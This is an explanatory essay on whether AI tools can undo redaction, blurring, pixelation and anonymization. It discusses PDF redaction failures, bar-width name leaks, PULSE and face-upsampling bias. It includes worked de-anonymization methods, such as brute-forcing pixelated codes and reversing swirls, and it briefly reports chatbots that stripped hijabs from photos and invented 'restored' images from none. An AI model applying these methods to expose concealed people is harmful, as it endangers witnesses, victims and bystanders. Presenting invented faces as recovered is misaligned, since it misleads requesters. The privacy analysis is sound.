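# How AI Systems Should Respond to Requests to Undo Redaction, Blurring and Anonymization

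## What does it mean to undo a redaction?

Redacting a document or image means removing or covering part of it before sharing it. A user might ask an AI chatbot to undo a redaction by uploading a photograph in which somebody has blurred one face and typing "Unblur the woman on the left." People make similar requests about text, asking a chatbot to read the words under a black bar or work out who wrote an unsigned post. Early in 2026, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to unblur the faces of alleged victims in the US government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as the German broadcaster DW reported in *Fact check* (2026).

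Redaction is one form of concealment, which here means any deliberate hiding of content or identity, including the use of a pseudonym or a mask worn in the street. In data protection, anonymization means changing data so that nobody can identify the people in it. Pseudonymization replaces names with codes or aliases that someone could still link back to people, for instance with a list of who is who. Re-identification, or de-anonymization, means working out who a person in such material is.

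### What happens to the hidden information

Methods of concealment that look similar on a screen can leave very different amounts of information behind. *Imago Obscura* (2025), a tool that helps people hide parts of their photographs, offers nine techniques, from a solid box to a cartoon-like avatar. Whether someone can undo the concealment depends more on what the technique did to the data than on how the result looks.

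A true black bar deletes what it covers. When someone paints over a face or a name in an image and saves the result, the file stores only black in that area. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a software collection for hiding faces, includes a solid mask of this sort and notes its drawback, "complete attribute loss", which means that age and expression are lost along with identity. On a page of text, though, the width of the bar still rules out some names.

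Blurring and pixelation degrade a picture without completely erasing it. A blurring filter replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, usually with weights that follow a bell curve. This can be written as y = k ∗ x, where x is the original picture, y is the blurred one, k is a small grid of weights, and ∗ means sliding that grid across the picture and averaging at each position. The default grid in *FDeID-Toolbox* is 51 pixels wide, so each pixel of the blurred face includes values from up to 25 pixels away on either side. Pixelation cuts the face into square blocks and gives each block its average colour. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, 256 values become one. According to *Privacy Blur* (2025), blurring is more popular because the pictures look better, but it leaves private information in the pixels in a form that people cannot perceive. Pixelation destroys more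 information, since many different faces would average out to the same set of blocks.

Sometimes a redaction covers the content without removing it. A PDF can store a line of text as characters and a black rectangle as a separate object on top. If someone draws the rectangle but leaves the characters in the file, the page looks the same on screen as one whose text was deleted. The equivalent on paper is covering ink with more ink. The National Archives of France explain in *Marie-Antoinette's Correspondence under X-Ray* that the French term for this alludes to caviar, which the black ink resembles.

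Other methods replace what they hide. For example, a researcher swaps each patient's name for a number, or software puts a synthetic face on a real body. *Face De-identification* (2024) ranks synthesis highest for privacy because a program can generate the new face without using the old one. A good synthetic face also leaves no visible gap, so a viewer may not know that anything is hidden.

A mask or veil prevents the camera from recording what it covers, so no file contains that information. *State of the Art of Audio- and Video-Based Solutions for AAL* (2022), a survey of monitoring technology for assisted living, treats interference with the recording as a separate category, which includes devices that find a camera's sensor and shine pulsing light at it. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) describes tests in which both chatbots removed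 the hijab from a picture of a woman. The models generated any hair that appeared. People also cover themselves for reasons other than anonymity, since a hijab leaves the face visible.

### Recovery, inference and invention

A model asked to undo concealment can do three different things, and the results may look alike. An old letter illustrates the difference.

In 1791 and 1792, while the French royal family lived under surveillance in the Tuileries Palace in Paris, Queen Marie-Antoinette wrote secretly to the Swedish count Axel von Fersen. Someone later inked over passages of the letters. One line now reads, in translation, "the letter of the 28th reached me", with the last words written above text that has been heavily crossed out.

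Recovery is getting hidden content back from traces that remain. Michelin, Pottier and Andraud (2021), in *2D macro-XRF to reveal redacted sections of French queen Marie-Antoinette secret correspondence*, scanned the redacted lines with X-rays that show which metals an ink contains. The ink used to redact them had about three times as much copper, relative to iron, as the ink of the letter, and a map of that ratio revealed the words "the letter of the 28th made my happiness" underneath. The writing on the paper determined the result, so if the queen had written different words, the map would have shown those instead.

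Inference means working out hidden content from context or outside sources. A historian without a scanner could still reason about the gap from its length, the date, and information about the pair in other documents. If the gap held a name, this evidence might leave only one candidate, making inference nearly as good as reading the name. More often, several candidates would remain, and a careful historian would acknowledge that the evidence doesn't settle which is right.

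Invention means producing plausible content that the evidence does not determine. Given only a scan of the black ink, a language model could complete the line with "gave me hope" or "reached me", and either would read well. Fersen wrote "reached me" above the redacted words as a substitute for them. Michelin and colleagues conclude that he was probably the censor, and that he added the phrase so that the sentence would still make sense if he had to show the letter to a third party.

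Researchers usually call invented content "hallucination." *HalluGen* (2025), a paper on image restoration, defines hallucinations as content that is visually plausible yet incorrect. For requests to undo concealment, it seems better to define hallucination by whether the evidence supports the content, rather than whether the content is correct, because a guess at a hidden face is still a guess even if it happens to be right, and the requester has no way to know that it is right. In the purest case, there is no source image at all. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* that both systems produced images when users asked them to "restore" a photograph that the users had never attached.

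Recovery, inference and invention also fail differently. When recovery fails, the failure is usually visible. Michelin and colleagues examined fifteen letters and reported that seven stayed unreadable because the two inks were too similar. A wrong inference comes with reasons that someone else can check. An invention always looks complete. A language model, for example, could supply fluent text for all fifteen letters.

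One person can mix these within a single text. Mohamedou Ould Slahi, a detainee at the US prison at Guantánamo Bay, wrote a diary that came out in 2015 with the government's black boxes in it. After his release, he filled the gaps for a second edition. *Mohamedou Ould Slahi's Guantánamo Diary through the Lens of In_Visibility* recounts that he had no access to the original text, so he worked from memory or reinvented the story. Memory is an outside source, so the parts he remembered are inference. The rest is invention, though he was the person best placed to attempt it. Slahi and his editor kept the boxes on the page in transparent form so that readers can see which words were restored, whereas a face sharpened by an image generator has no such marking.

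How much can be recovered, inferred or invented depends on the kind of concealment. Text under a drawn box can be fully recovered. A blurred face can be partly recovered, and a model that returns a sharp portrait has added detail that wasn't in the image. If a black bar has replaced the original content, or the person was wearing a mask, there is nothing to recover behind it, and a model can only infer or invent. Anyone who holds the list of names can reverse a pseudonym, and others can sometimes infer who the person is from what they wrote. A model can invent an answer in all of these cases, so its confidence alone is little evidence that the answer is correct.

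### The people involved

Each request involves a concealed person, a concealer who hid them, and a requester who asks the model to undo the concealment. One person can fill more than one of these roles.

A woman who blurs her own face before she posts a picture is both the concealer and the concealed person. The messaging app Signal added a blur tool in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. *Blur tools for Signal* (moxie0, 2020) presented it as protection for "the people in the photos you share". The tool therefore also serves a protester who blurs her friends, in which case the concealer and the concealed are different people who want the same thing.

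Under the UK's *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, a judge in a criminal case can order that a witness's name be kept out of the case papers, that the witness testify under a pseudonym or behind a screen, and that equipment alter the witness's voice. A single order can therefore delete, replace and cover identifying information. The judge and jury must still be able to see the witness and hear the natural voice. The identity is typically hidden from the defendant, and the court must weigh the defendant's general right to know who the witness is. Someone who asks to undo a concealment can therefore have a serious claim even when everybody would call the concealment legitimate.

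The person who hides information and the person it concerns can also be opponents. The World's *US censors make 2,500 cuts to first-ever published diary by Guantanamo detainee* (2015) is about Slahi's book, and The Intercept (2015) pointed out that the book's first word is a black bar. The book describes torture and abuse in US custody. Slahi wrote it to take his case directly to the public, and in an account published by the ACLU of Tennessee, a civil liberties group, he recalls readers asking when they could have it uncensored. The Obama administration acknowledged that officials may be tempted to hide the wrong things when it issued *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which forbade them to classify information in order to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. Readers of the diary can't tell by looking at a black bar whether it hides a real secret or an embarrassment.

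People sometimes conceal others without consulting them. The broadcaster RFE/RL describes several cases in which ultra-Orthodox newspapers removed women from photographs for reasons of "modesty". One New York paper erased Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, from a White House photograph. Restoring her to the picture probably wouldn't go against her wishes.

Many cases fall between these. Michelin and colleagues think that Fersen inked over the letters to protect the queen's honour, "or maybe also his own interests". They had the paper, the ink and almost 150 years of historians' work to draw on, and they still could not settle whose interests he was protecting. A chatbot with only an image file and a sentence from a stranger has much less evidence for judging whom a redaction protects.

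### Damage that nobody intended

Much illegible material became that way by accident, because a hand shook, a print faded, or a phone saved the picture too small. Nobody meant to hide anything, so restoring it doesn't go against anyone's wishes. For example, a man who asks a model to sharpen his grandparents' faded wedding portrait wants ordinary restoration and isn't exposing anyone, though he should know that the model may well invent part of the result.

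Good enough evidence can distinguish deliberate concealment from damage by damp or sunlight. Michelin and colleagues compare the censored letters with palimpsests, old manuscripts whose owners erased the text to reuse the parchment. Erasure removes the writing, but the censor left it in place and traced over it exactly in tight loops, adding extra characters to confuse readers.

A model rarely has evidence of that quality. A camera that moves during the exposure also averages neighbouring points, so y = k ∗ x still roughly holds, but the weights form a streak instead of a bell curve. An out-of-focus lens spreads each point into a small disc, which can look very much like deliberate blur. An enlarged thumbnail shows the same blocks as a pixelated face. A smear with a clean oval edge, on one face in an otherwise sharp photograph, is almost certainly deliberate, while a smear across the whole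 frame usually is not. But a user can crop the picture down to the face, innocently or not, which removes that clue. The wording of the request is less helpful, since "restore" and "enhance" fit both accidental and deliberate blur.

Models also mistake hidden regions for ordinary parts of an image, and a model that makes this mistake can't consider who hid the region. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026), which studies models that describe images, gives an example in which a model reported animals such as dogs or cows after the chickens in a scene by a fence were blurred or masked.

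### Why the technical facts come first

The central question is when, if ever, a model should treat concealment as a wish it must respect. This is hard to answer from principle alone, because the arguments for privacy and for the public's right to know both rest on assumptions about what the model can do.

Refusing to unblur the woman on the left because that would expose her assumes that the model could expose her. If it can only draw a stranger, the danger is that the requester may believe the drawing and someone who happens to resemble it may suffer for it. A refusal that cites her privacy would then mislead the requester too, by implying that her face can still be recovered from the image. With a box over live text, by contrast, the model's answer would be accurate and the exposure real, but anyone who can copy and paste could get the same words without a model. What a refusal protects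 depends on what the file still contains, which is easiest to establish for documents.

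## When is the hidden content still in the file?

### Text under a box

When someone draws a box over text in a PDF but leaves the characters in the file, tools that extract text, such as search or copy and paste, can still read them.

A chatbot that accepts PDFs needs a program of this kind to turn the file into input for the model. If the program extracts the characters, the model receives the covered words along with the visible ones, possibly with no sign that a box lay over them. A user who asks for a summary of a court filing could then get redacted details even though nobody tried to undo the redaction. If the program instead takes a picture of each page, the model receives only black pixels in place of the covered words. A system that reads pages both ways could compare the results, and words that appear in the text but not in the picture would be good evidence of a failed redaction.

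In December 2025, the US Justice Department published a large set of files on Epstein under a new transparency law. Reddit and TikTok users soon noticed that they could copy blacked-out passages from one document and paste the words into another. Cohen reported in *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands’ 2020 civil racketeering case* that CNN had verified faulty redactions in at least one document, and that the mistake apparently wasn't the department's. The attorney general's office of the US Virgin Islands had posted the filing with the faulty boxes in 2021, in a lawsuit against Epstein's estate. The filing became an exhibit in a related case in 2022, and the department later put that case's entire docket online.

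The department's main release that month seems to have been properly redacted. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, examined a small random sample of its 4,085 PDFs for the PDF Association, an industry body. In the files he checked, the black boxes were part of the page image itself, with nothing underneath. The viral reports he looked into were about other files, including court exhibits. In a later, larger release, readers could reveal the text under some redactions by double-clicking on them, according to The Standard's *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files*. So a headline about "the Epstein redactions" is a poor guide to whether a particular box covers text that is still in the file.

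These failures affect a small share of documents, but there are many of them. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, searched about ten million US court documents and found 6,541 names still in the file under a box, across 710 documents. They also tested 11 popular redaction tools and found that two left the text in place. The developers of both have since fixed the fault.

### Pixelated and blurred text

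Pixelation destroys information, so nobody can reverse it directly. But if the hidden content is text and must be one of a limited number of possibilities, an attacker can draw each one, pixelate it in the same way, and see which result matches the published picture.

Suppose someone shares a screenshot with a pixelated four-digit code, and the grid happens to give each digit two blocks, one for its upper half and one for its lower half. There are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible codes. Each block has a grey level between 0 (black) and 255 (white), so the published picture contains eight numbers, y₁ to y₈. For each candidate code c, the attacker calculates the eight numbers f₁(c) to f₈(c) that it would have produced, and adds up the squared differences:

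D(c) = (y₁ − f₁(c))² + … + (y₈ − f₈(c))²

The code with the smallest D is the best guess. Suppose the published blocks for the first digit have grey levels of 198 and 171. A drawn 4 gives 200 and 170, a 1 gives 215 and 215, and a 7 gives 180 and 220. The sums of squared differences are 5, 2,225 and 2,725, so the 4 is the closest match by far, even though image compression has slightly shifted both published values.

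A computer can make 10,000 such comparisons quickly. In this example 40 would be enough, because each pair of blocks depends on a single digit, so the attacker can test the ten possibilities for each digit separately. Noise adds little protection. Even if it left only ten distinguishable shades of grey in each block, eight blocks could still show 10⁸ patterns, 10,000 times the number of codes. Some digits, such as 3 and 8, may still be hard to tell apart.

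The method weakens as the blocks grow, because larger blocks leave less detail, as *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) notes. If a single block covered the whole code, only one grey level would remain. The 10,000 codes would then share at most 256 levels, an average of at least 39 codes per level, so the attacker would end up with a shortlist.

The same attack can be used on blurred text, since the attacker can blur each candidate too. In both cases the attacker has to know the font and size of the hidden text, but can often work them out from the readable text around it.

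Longer passages have too many possibilities to test one by one. In *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction*, Hill, Zhou and colleagues (2016) instead used hidden Markov models, statistical models that treat the text as a chain of unseen letters, each producing a few visible blocks, and look for the most probable chain. They recovered both short and indefinitely long text, and reported near-perfect results for many common fonts and settings. In 2022 the security firm Bishop Fox released Unredacter, a free program that guesses pixelated text one character at a time. Bishop Fox's *Never, Ever, Ever Use Pixelation for Redacting Text* advises using only black bars, and counts blurring and swirling as mistakes too.

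A chatbot that can write and run code could make a comparison like this. One that just looks at the picture and replies with four digits probably hasn't made one, and its answer may be no better than a guess. Sharpening a blurred face is a different problem, partly because nobody can list every possible face in the same way.

### What the layout gives away

A black bar over the same four-digit code leaves no grey levels to compare. Its width doesn't help either, because in most fonts all ten digits are equally wide. Names are less safe, since letters usually differ in width. In the version of Times New Roman that Microsoft Word uses, an "m" is 1,593 units wide and an "i" is 569. Bland and colleagues note that "martian", "templar" and "mineral" have exactly the same width in this font. Each is 6,256 units wide and "cat" is 2,387, so a bar that fits one of the longer words rules out "cat".

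They also found a subtler leak. Word's record of where letters belong differs slightly from the widths in the font. When Word saves a document as a PDF, it corrects for this difference with tiny shifts. The error being corrected accumulates from left to right, so the position of a visible letter can depend on the letters of a name earlier in the line. In 12-point type, the shifts come in steps of 1/6,000 of an inch, too small to see. Many redaction tools delete the name but leave everything else exactly where it was, including the shifts.

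Bland and colleagues built a program that exploits both leaks by matching candidates, much as in the pixelation example. It takes a list of names, works out the layout each would have produced, and discards those that don't fit, so it can only find a name that is on the list. It tested 80,000 names a second on an ordinary laptop.

They simulated redactions in *New York Times* articles, using names in proportion to their frequency in the voter rolls of three US states. They measured the leaked information in bits, where each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Identifying a surname takes 13.1 bits on average, and a full name 19.6. The table gives some of their results for 10-point type.

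| Font and software | Bits leaked about a surname | Best guess at surname is right | Best guess at full name is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, Google Docs | 7.8 | 28% | 4% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% | 20% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% | 38% |

In Courier, where every character has the same width, the information leaked about a surname fell to 2.7 bits, because the bar reveals only the number of letters. Even that can help someone who has a short list of possible names. Wyatt observed that some of the Epstein files use Courier, so a reader can count the hidden characters by comparing the bar with the rows of text above and below it.

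Redacted names were harder to recover from real documents than from the simulated ones. Bland and colleagues tested 711 redacted names in documents released under the US Freedom of Information Act against a list of 15 billion combinations of first name and surname. In 382 cases nothing matched, often because the document gave the name in a form that wasn't on the list. Only three cases produced a single name, and the median was 494 candidates. None of the 58 names in reports by government inspectors was narrowed to one candidate.

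They could check the program's results in two further cases, because the court had left the real names under the box. The program returned 24 candidates for one and 210 for the other. Both lists included the right name, but it was not the most common name in either, so a program that reported only the most likely name would have been wrong both times.

How alarming these results are depends on what the attacker already knows. A list of 494 strangers doesn't identify anyone, but the same measurements may leave only one candidate if the attacker knows that the name belongs to one of 30 people in an office. The result is then partly recovery, because the width of the bar is in the file, and partly inference, because the list of colleagues comes from outside it.

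Turning the page into an image reduces the leak but doesn't remove it. In a test with ten names, the exact width of the gap revealed about 11 bits of information, and its width in a 300-dots-per-inch image revealed about 8.

### Guessing the missing words from context

The sentence around a gap can also reveal the missing text. If a message reads "I live in [PLACE] and can see the Golden Gate Bridge from my kitchen", a reader can guess San Francisco without any measurements. Language models are well suited to this kind of inference because they learn to predict text from its context.

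*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) compares two ways of hiding personal details from a model. Jathanna's program runs on the user's computer and replaces names, addresses and numbers with realistic substitutes before a message is sent to a chatbot, so "Sarah Mitchell" might become "Ashley Wise". The usual alternative is a visible placeholder such as "[PERSON]", which Jathanna produced with Microsoft's Presidio. Jathanna gave messages of both kinds to Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and instructed it to recover the original details, telling it that a program had replaced them and which types of information were affected.

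Across 100 messages containing 196 hidden details, the model recovered three details from the placeholder versions (one of 53 people's names and two of 17 place names) and none from the substituted versions. Jathanna suggests that placeholders are weaker because they mark where something is missing, whereas a false name looks like any other name.

That explanation is plausible, but three recoveries against none is thin evidence for it. If the two methods were equally good, all three recoveries would fall on the placeholder side by chance about one time in eight. The low rates are also weak evidence about messages from real people, because another model wrote the test messages from a prompt and the details were fictional. A made-up name has no link to the rest of its message, and there is no public record of its owner to search.

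Jathanna also argues that a stronger model would do no better, because a substitute has no statistical relationship to the value it replaced. That is true of the substitute alone, but the rest of the message is unchanged, so "I live in Leeds and can see the Golden Gate Bridge from my kitchen" still points to San Francisco. He accepts that context can sometimes leave only one plausible answer, as when someone describes herself as the only radiologist at a particular hospital. A stronger model would probably be better at noticing such clues.

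### Transformations that can run backwards

SurrogateShield keeps an encrypted list of its substitutions on the user's computer so that it can put the real names back into the chatbot's reply. The concealment is designed to be reversible by anyone who can open that list. Other methods turn out to be reversible even though the person using them expected the concealment to be permanent.

The best-known example is the case of Christopher Neil. Photographs circulating online showed a man, his face hidden by a swirl effect, sexually abusing boys. In 2007 specialists at Germany's federal police reversed the swirl, and Interpol published the resulting face and asked the public to identify him. People identified him as Neil, a Canadian teacher, and police in Thailand arrested him within two weeks.

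A swirl mostly moves pixels around instead of averaging them as a blur does, even though it looks more destructive. It rotates each point around a centre by an angle a(r) that depends on the point's distance r from that centre, so rotating the point back by a(r) undoes the change. Apart from some slight smoothing, the whole face is still in the picture. An ordinary swirl filter also has only a few settings, so there is little to guess. The German police therefore recovered the face in the strict sense.

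Engineers can make a transformation that is just as reversible but has too many possible settings for anyone to guess. *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models* (Labarbarie, Itier and Puech, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns random noise into a picture in small steps. Running the steps in reverse converts a real face into a grid of noise-like numbers, z. A secret 128-bit key, one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, determines a second grid, r, of +1s and −1s. Multiplying z by r flips the sign of some of the numbers, and the generator turns the result into a realistic face of somebody else. Anyone with the key can convert that face back into numbers and multiply by r again. Since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1, this restores z, and with it the original face.

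In practice the restoration is imperfect. Labarbarie and colleagues tested it on pairs of photographs of the same person, using face-recognition software set to a false-match rate of at most one in a thousand. One system, ArcFace, matched 99% of the untouched pairs, under 1% after anonymization, and about 71% after restoration with the right key. Another system, FaceNet, matched only 39% after restoration.

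A key with a single wrong bit failed completely, and produced either a badly damaged image or a different, realistic face. Labarbarie and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an attacker who gets a convincing face can't tell whether it is the correct one. A chatbot without the key is in the same position, and any face it returned would be invented. A viewer also can't tell from looking at a synthetic face whether a key exists. G2Face, an earlier method the researchers tested, hides the original face inside the new image and restores it whatever key the user supplies.

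### What makes a redaction irreversible

A redaction is irreversible if the published file would have been identical whatever the hidden content had been. No analysis of the file can then favour one possible original over another. A swirled face and a pixelated code clearly fail this test. A black bar cut to the width of a name fails it slightly, because a longer name would have needed a longer bar.

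For text, the surest method is to replace the sensitive words in the original document with something meaningless, such as "REDACTED", and then create the PDF. The US National Security Agency recommends this, and Bland and colleagues think it is probably the only perfectly secure way. The widths, the shifts and any hidden text layer then all come from the replacement. The order matters because a PDF can store later changes at the end of the file and leave the earlier version intact. Wyatt found a record of the Justice Department's software in this kind of leftover data, which normal PDF programs don't show. That record was harmless, but a name could survive in the same way.

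Replacing words changes the page layout, which some courts and agencies may not allow in a document whose authenticity matters. In such cases, Bland and colleagues advise redacting the whole line on which a name appears, or at least enough neighbouring words to make guessing hard. For a photograph, the equivalent is a solid box larger than the face, saved into the pixels of a new file that omits the original's metadata and preview image.

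These measures protect only against analysis of the file itself. Another copy may be in circulation with the name left in, and covering the radiologist's name won't protect her if the next sentence mentions her hospital.

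## Why do AI image tools invent a face instead of recovering it?

Trying every candidate works on a pixelated code but not on a face. Even with a complete set of possible faces, you couldn't tell which was the right one, because a badly degraded picture matches many of them equally well.

### More unknowns than equations

Suppose someone shrinks a grey portrait of 128 by 128 pixels to 16 by 16. The portrait has 128 × 128 = 16,384 grey levels and the small picture has 256, so each small pixel replaces a block of 64 pixels with their average:

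y = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆₄) / 64

Recovering the portrait means finding the 64 values of x in each block from its one known value, y. That gives 256 equations for 16,384 unknowns. A unique solution normally needs at least as many equations as unknowns, and this problem is 16,128 equations short.

A block of just four pixels shows the effect. Each of these blocks has an average grey level of 100:

| Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | What it might show |
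|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Even skin |
| 40 | 40 | 160 | 160 | The lower edge of an eyebrow |
| 10 | 130 | 130 | 130 | A mole |

After shrinking, all three become the same pixel. So do more than 8.7 million other combinations of four whole numbers that add up to 400. Most images that shrink to the same pixelated portrait would look like static, but many would look like faces. In The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020), the artist Mario Klingemann estimated that there were "probably millions" of possible faces for one pixelated portrait and said they were all equally "correct".

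An ordinary blur keeps the picture at its original size, so in theory there is one equation for each unknown original pixel. But a wide blur averages almost the same set of values for neighbouring pixels, so their equations are nearly identical. Rounding the results to whole grey levels then removes many of the small differences between them.

With a black box, the equation for each covered pixel is simply 0 = 0 · x, where x is the original grey level. Every value from 0 to 255 satisfies it, so the file does not constrain what lies under the box. Grey hair above the box may suggest an older person, but that description fits millions of people. A mask worn in the photo has the same effect on the part of the face it covers.

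### How a model settles on one face

An image generator fills the gap with what it has learned about faces in general. In symbols, with x for a possible original and y for the picture the user supplied:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The left side is how probable the original x is, given the picture y. It is proportional to p(y | x), which measures how well x would account for the picture, multiplied by p(x), which measures how common images like x are. A model learns p(x) from its training data.

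In the four-pixel example, plain skin, an eyebrow and a mole all fit the average of 100 equally well, so p(y | x) is the same for all three. The choice then depends entirely on p(x), which reflects what faces in the training data usually have at that spot. On a cheek, that is nearly always plain skin. A friend might recognize someone by a mole, but the tool tends to leave it out because few other people have one there.

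Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, built a program that makes these two requirements unusually explicit. It relies on StyleGAN, a generator from the chipmaker Nvidia that turns a list of numbers, z, into a sharp face, G(z). PULSE starts from a random z, generates the face, shrinks it and compares the result with the user's small picture. It then adjusts z to reduce the difference

‖DS(G(z)) − y‖

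where DS stands for shrinking. A hundred adjustments take about five seconds and usually end in a realistic face that shrinks to almost exactly the picture supplied. A different random start can end in a visibly different person who fits just as well. Users also tried the program on the crying emoji, according to The Verge, and got a human face for that too.

PULSE at least checks its output against the input. A general image editor, which draws a new picture from an upload and a written instruction, may not do this, so the face it draws may not match even the pixels that survived.

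### Why a sharper face can be less faithful

A restored picture can be good because it is close to the original or because it looks like a real photograph, whoever it shows. Researchers call the difference from the original "distortion" and the realism "perceptual quality".

These two goals conflict even in a block of four pixels. Suppose the block's average is 100 and only two originals are possible, both equally likely, with either dark above light (40, 40, 160, 160) or light above dark (160, 160, 40, 40). The guess with the smallest expected squared error is flat grey (100 at every pixel). It is off by 60 at every pixel whichever original is true, for a total squared error of 4 × 60² = 14,400. But neither original is flat grey, so anyone who knows the two possibilities can tell that the grey block is artificial.

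To produce a realistic image, the program has to pick one of the two edges. Half the time it picks the right one and the error is zero. The other half, it is wrong by 120 at each of the four pixels, for a squared error of 4 × 120² = 57,600. The average is 28,800, twice the error of the grey block. Similarly, when reconstructing a whole face, a program built to minimize this error returns a blur, while one built to produce realistic images returns sharp features that may belong to nobody in the picture.

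Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that the conflict is general whenever the degraded picture doesn't determine the original. They defined the best realism that any method can reach at a given level of error:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

Here X is the original image and X̂ is the restored one. Δ measures the difference between them, E averages that difference over many images, and D is the largest average difference allowed. The term d(p_X, p_X̂) is the distance between the distributions of real and restored images. When it is zero, nobody could tell the two kinds apart better than by guessing at random. The minimum is over all possible restoration methods.

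Blau and Michaeli proved that P(D) never rises as D rises. Once a method has reached this limit, it can produce more realistic images only by increasing its average error. The result holds for any measure of difference, so scoring accuracy in another way wouldn't remove the conflict, although they found it milder for measures that compare content instead of single pixels. They also plotted 16 programs that enlarge images fourfold, and none was both very accurate and very realistic. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) covers an extension that adds the amount of compression as a third quantity.

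A sharp picture can still be accurate under the theorem. A poor method can improve in both accuracy and realism until it reaches the limit. Blau and Michaeli also showed that, for squared error, perfect realism never requires more than double the smallest achievable error, the same ratio as in the four-pixel example. If a photograph is only slightly soft, the smallest achievable error is tiny, so doubling it is harmless. For a face that survives as 256 grey squares, that error is large even before it is doubled.

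Menon and colleagues measured both perceived quality and pixel accuracy on faces enlarged from 16 by 16 to 128 by 128 pixels. Forty raters gave PULSE's faces an average of 3.60 out of 5 for quality, close to the 3.74 they gave real photographs. Plain interpolation, which only blends neighbouring pixels and leaves the face blurry, got 1.34. Yet the blurry version was closer to the original, scoring 23.4 decibels on the standard measure of pixel accuracy against 22.0 for PULSE, which means PULSE had roughly 38% more squared error. Menon and colleagues weren't aiming for pixel accuracy and don't regard that measure as meaningful for their work. Still, someone hoping to learn what a person looks like could get a worse estimate from a convincing face than from a blurry one.

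### The pixelated Obama

In June 2020 a Twitter user posted a version of PULSE that anyone could run. A day later, another user replied with a pixelated picture of Barack Obama and the white man's face that the program had produced from it. The Verge reported that the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white, and VentureBeat reported the same of Muhammad Ali.

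These answers could all be correct by the program's own test, because a white man's face can shrink to the same pixels as Obama's. The average brightness of a block doesn't distinguish darker skin in good light from paler skin in shadow. Since the input fit more than one answer, something in the system caused it to keep producing the same kind.

Researchers disagreed sharply about the cause. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training data. He said StyleGAN had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who studies fairness in AI, replied that biased data alone can't explain such harms, in an exchange that The Gradient, an online AI magazine, later collected. LeCun answered that he had meant data was the main cause in this case, not the only one. Klingemann got more varied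 faces from the same generator by changing how he searched it, which pointed to the search method as a cause.

Menon and colleagues considered several explanations and leaned towards the generator as the cause. They cited an analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% Black. Starting their search from many more random points didn't seem to help, which is hard to reconcile with Klingemann's result. They acknowledged that one reason they had missed the problem was that the standard test set of celebrity faces is almost 90% white. Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability, told The Verge that failing to test for this was negligence.

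An experiment with cats and dogs does much to resolve the dispute. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) ran PULSE with a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. It turned 80% of the cats into dogs but only 2% of the dogs into cats. Reversing the training proportions reversed the errors, so LeCun was right that the data determined the direction of the errors. But the method greatly enlarged the imbalance. If the inputs had the same 80:20 mix, fewer than 6% of the outputs would be cats at these error rates.

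The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a blurry picture is twice as likely to come from a given cat as from a given dog, and that this is the strongest evidence the blur ever provides. The chance that the animal is a dog is then

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3

When an image is twice as likely to show a dog as a cat, a program that always picks the likelier answer will never produce a cat. Jalal and colleagues recommend drawing an answer at random in proportion to its probability, which would produce a dog two times in three and a cat one time in three. In their tests, this method made about as many errors in each direction.

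Later evidence also suggests that the effect of training data depends on the method. *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds of program trained on a racially balanced set of faces and on a skewed version of it. One, based on diffusion, was the fairest of the five after balanced training and the least fair after skewed training. The fairness of the random-draw approach hardly changed. None of the five produced statistically fair results.

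Fairness in this sense applies to groups. It doesn't make any single face accurate, because the program still picks at random from the faces that fit. Jalal and colleagues count it as a benefit that dissatisfied users can run the program again until the result represents them. That makes sense for someone restoring a picture of herself, but someone who already suspects a neighbour could also rerun it until the neighbour appeared.

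### What newer restoration tools add

Restoration has improved a good deal since PULSE. *HonestFace* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives the model more evidence by supplying several sharp photographs of the same person along with the degraded one. The program takes fine details such as eye colour from the reference photograph whose pose fits best, and a more general description of the person's identity from all of them.

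The researchers measured success with ArcFace, a face-recognition system that turns each face into a long list of numbers. Two such lists can be treated as arrows and compared by the angle between them, where 0° would mean that ArcFace detected no difference. On one test set, the average angle between the restored face and the true face was 26.1° for HonestFace and 30.6° for the best competing method. Without the parts that read the reference photographs, HonestFace's average rose to 30.1°. In one example, HonestFace correctly restored a mole at the corner of an eye that the other programs missed or distorted.

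So a model can get a mole right if it is given other pictures that show it. This is inference from outside sources, and it depends on the requester having photographs of the right person. The method is useful for a family that has one ruined portrait and many good photographs of the same person. It can't identify a stranger, because the requester must already know who the person is to supply the photographs. Given photographs of the wrong man, the model would presumably make the face look more like his.

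Jingkai Wang and colleagues, some of whom work for the phone maker vivo, suggest that manufacturers could store celebrities' faces on a phone. The phone would automatically recognize a singer in a distant concert shot and use the stored face to sharpen the picture. If it misidentified a tribute act as the star, it might give the performer the star's face without anyone intending it.

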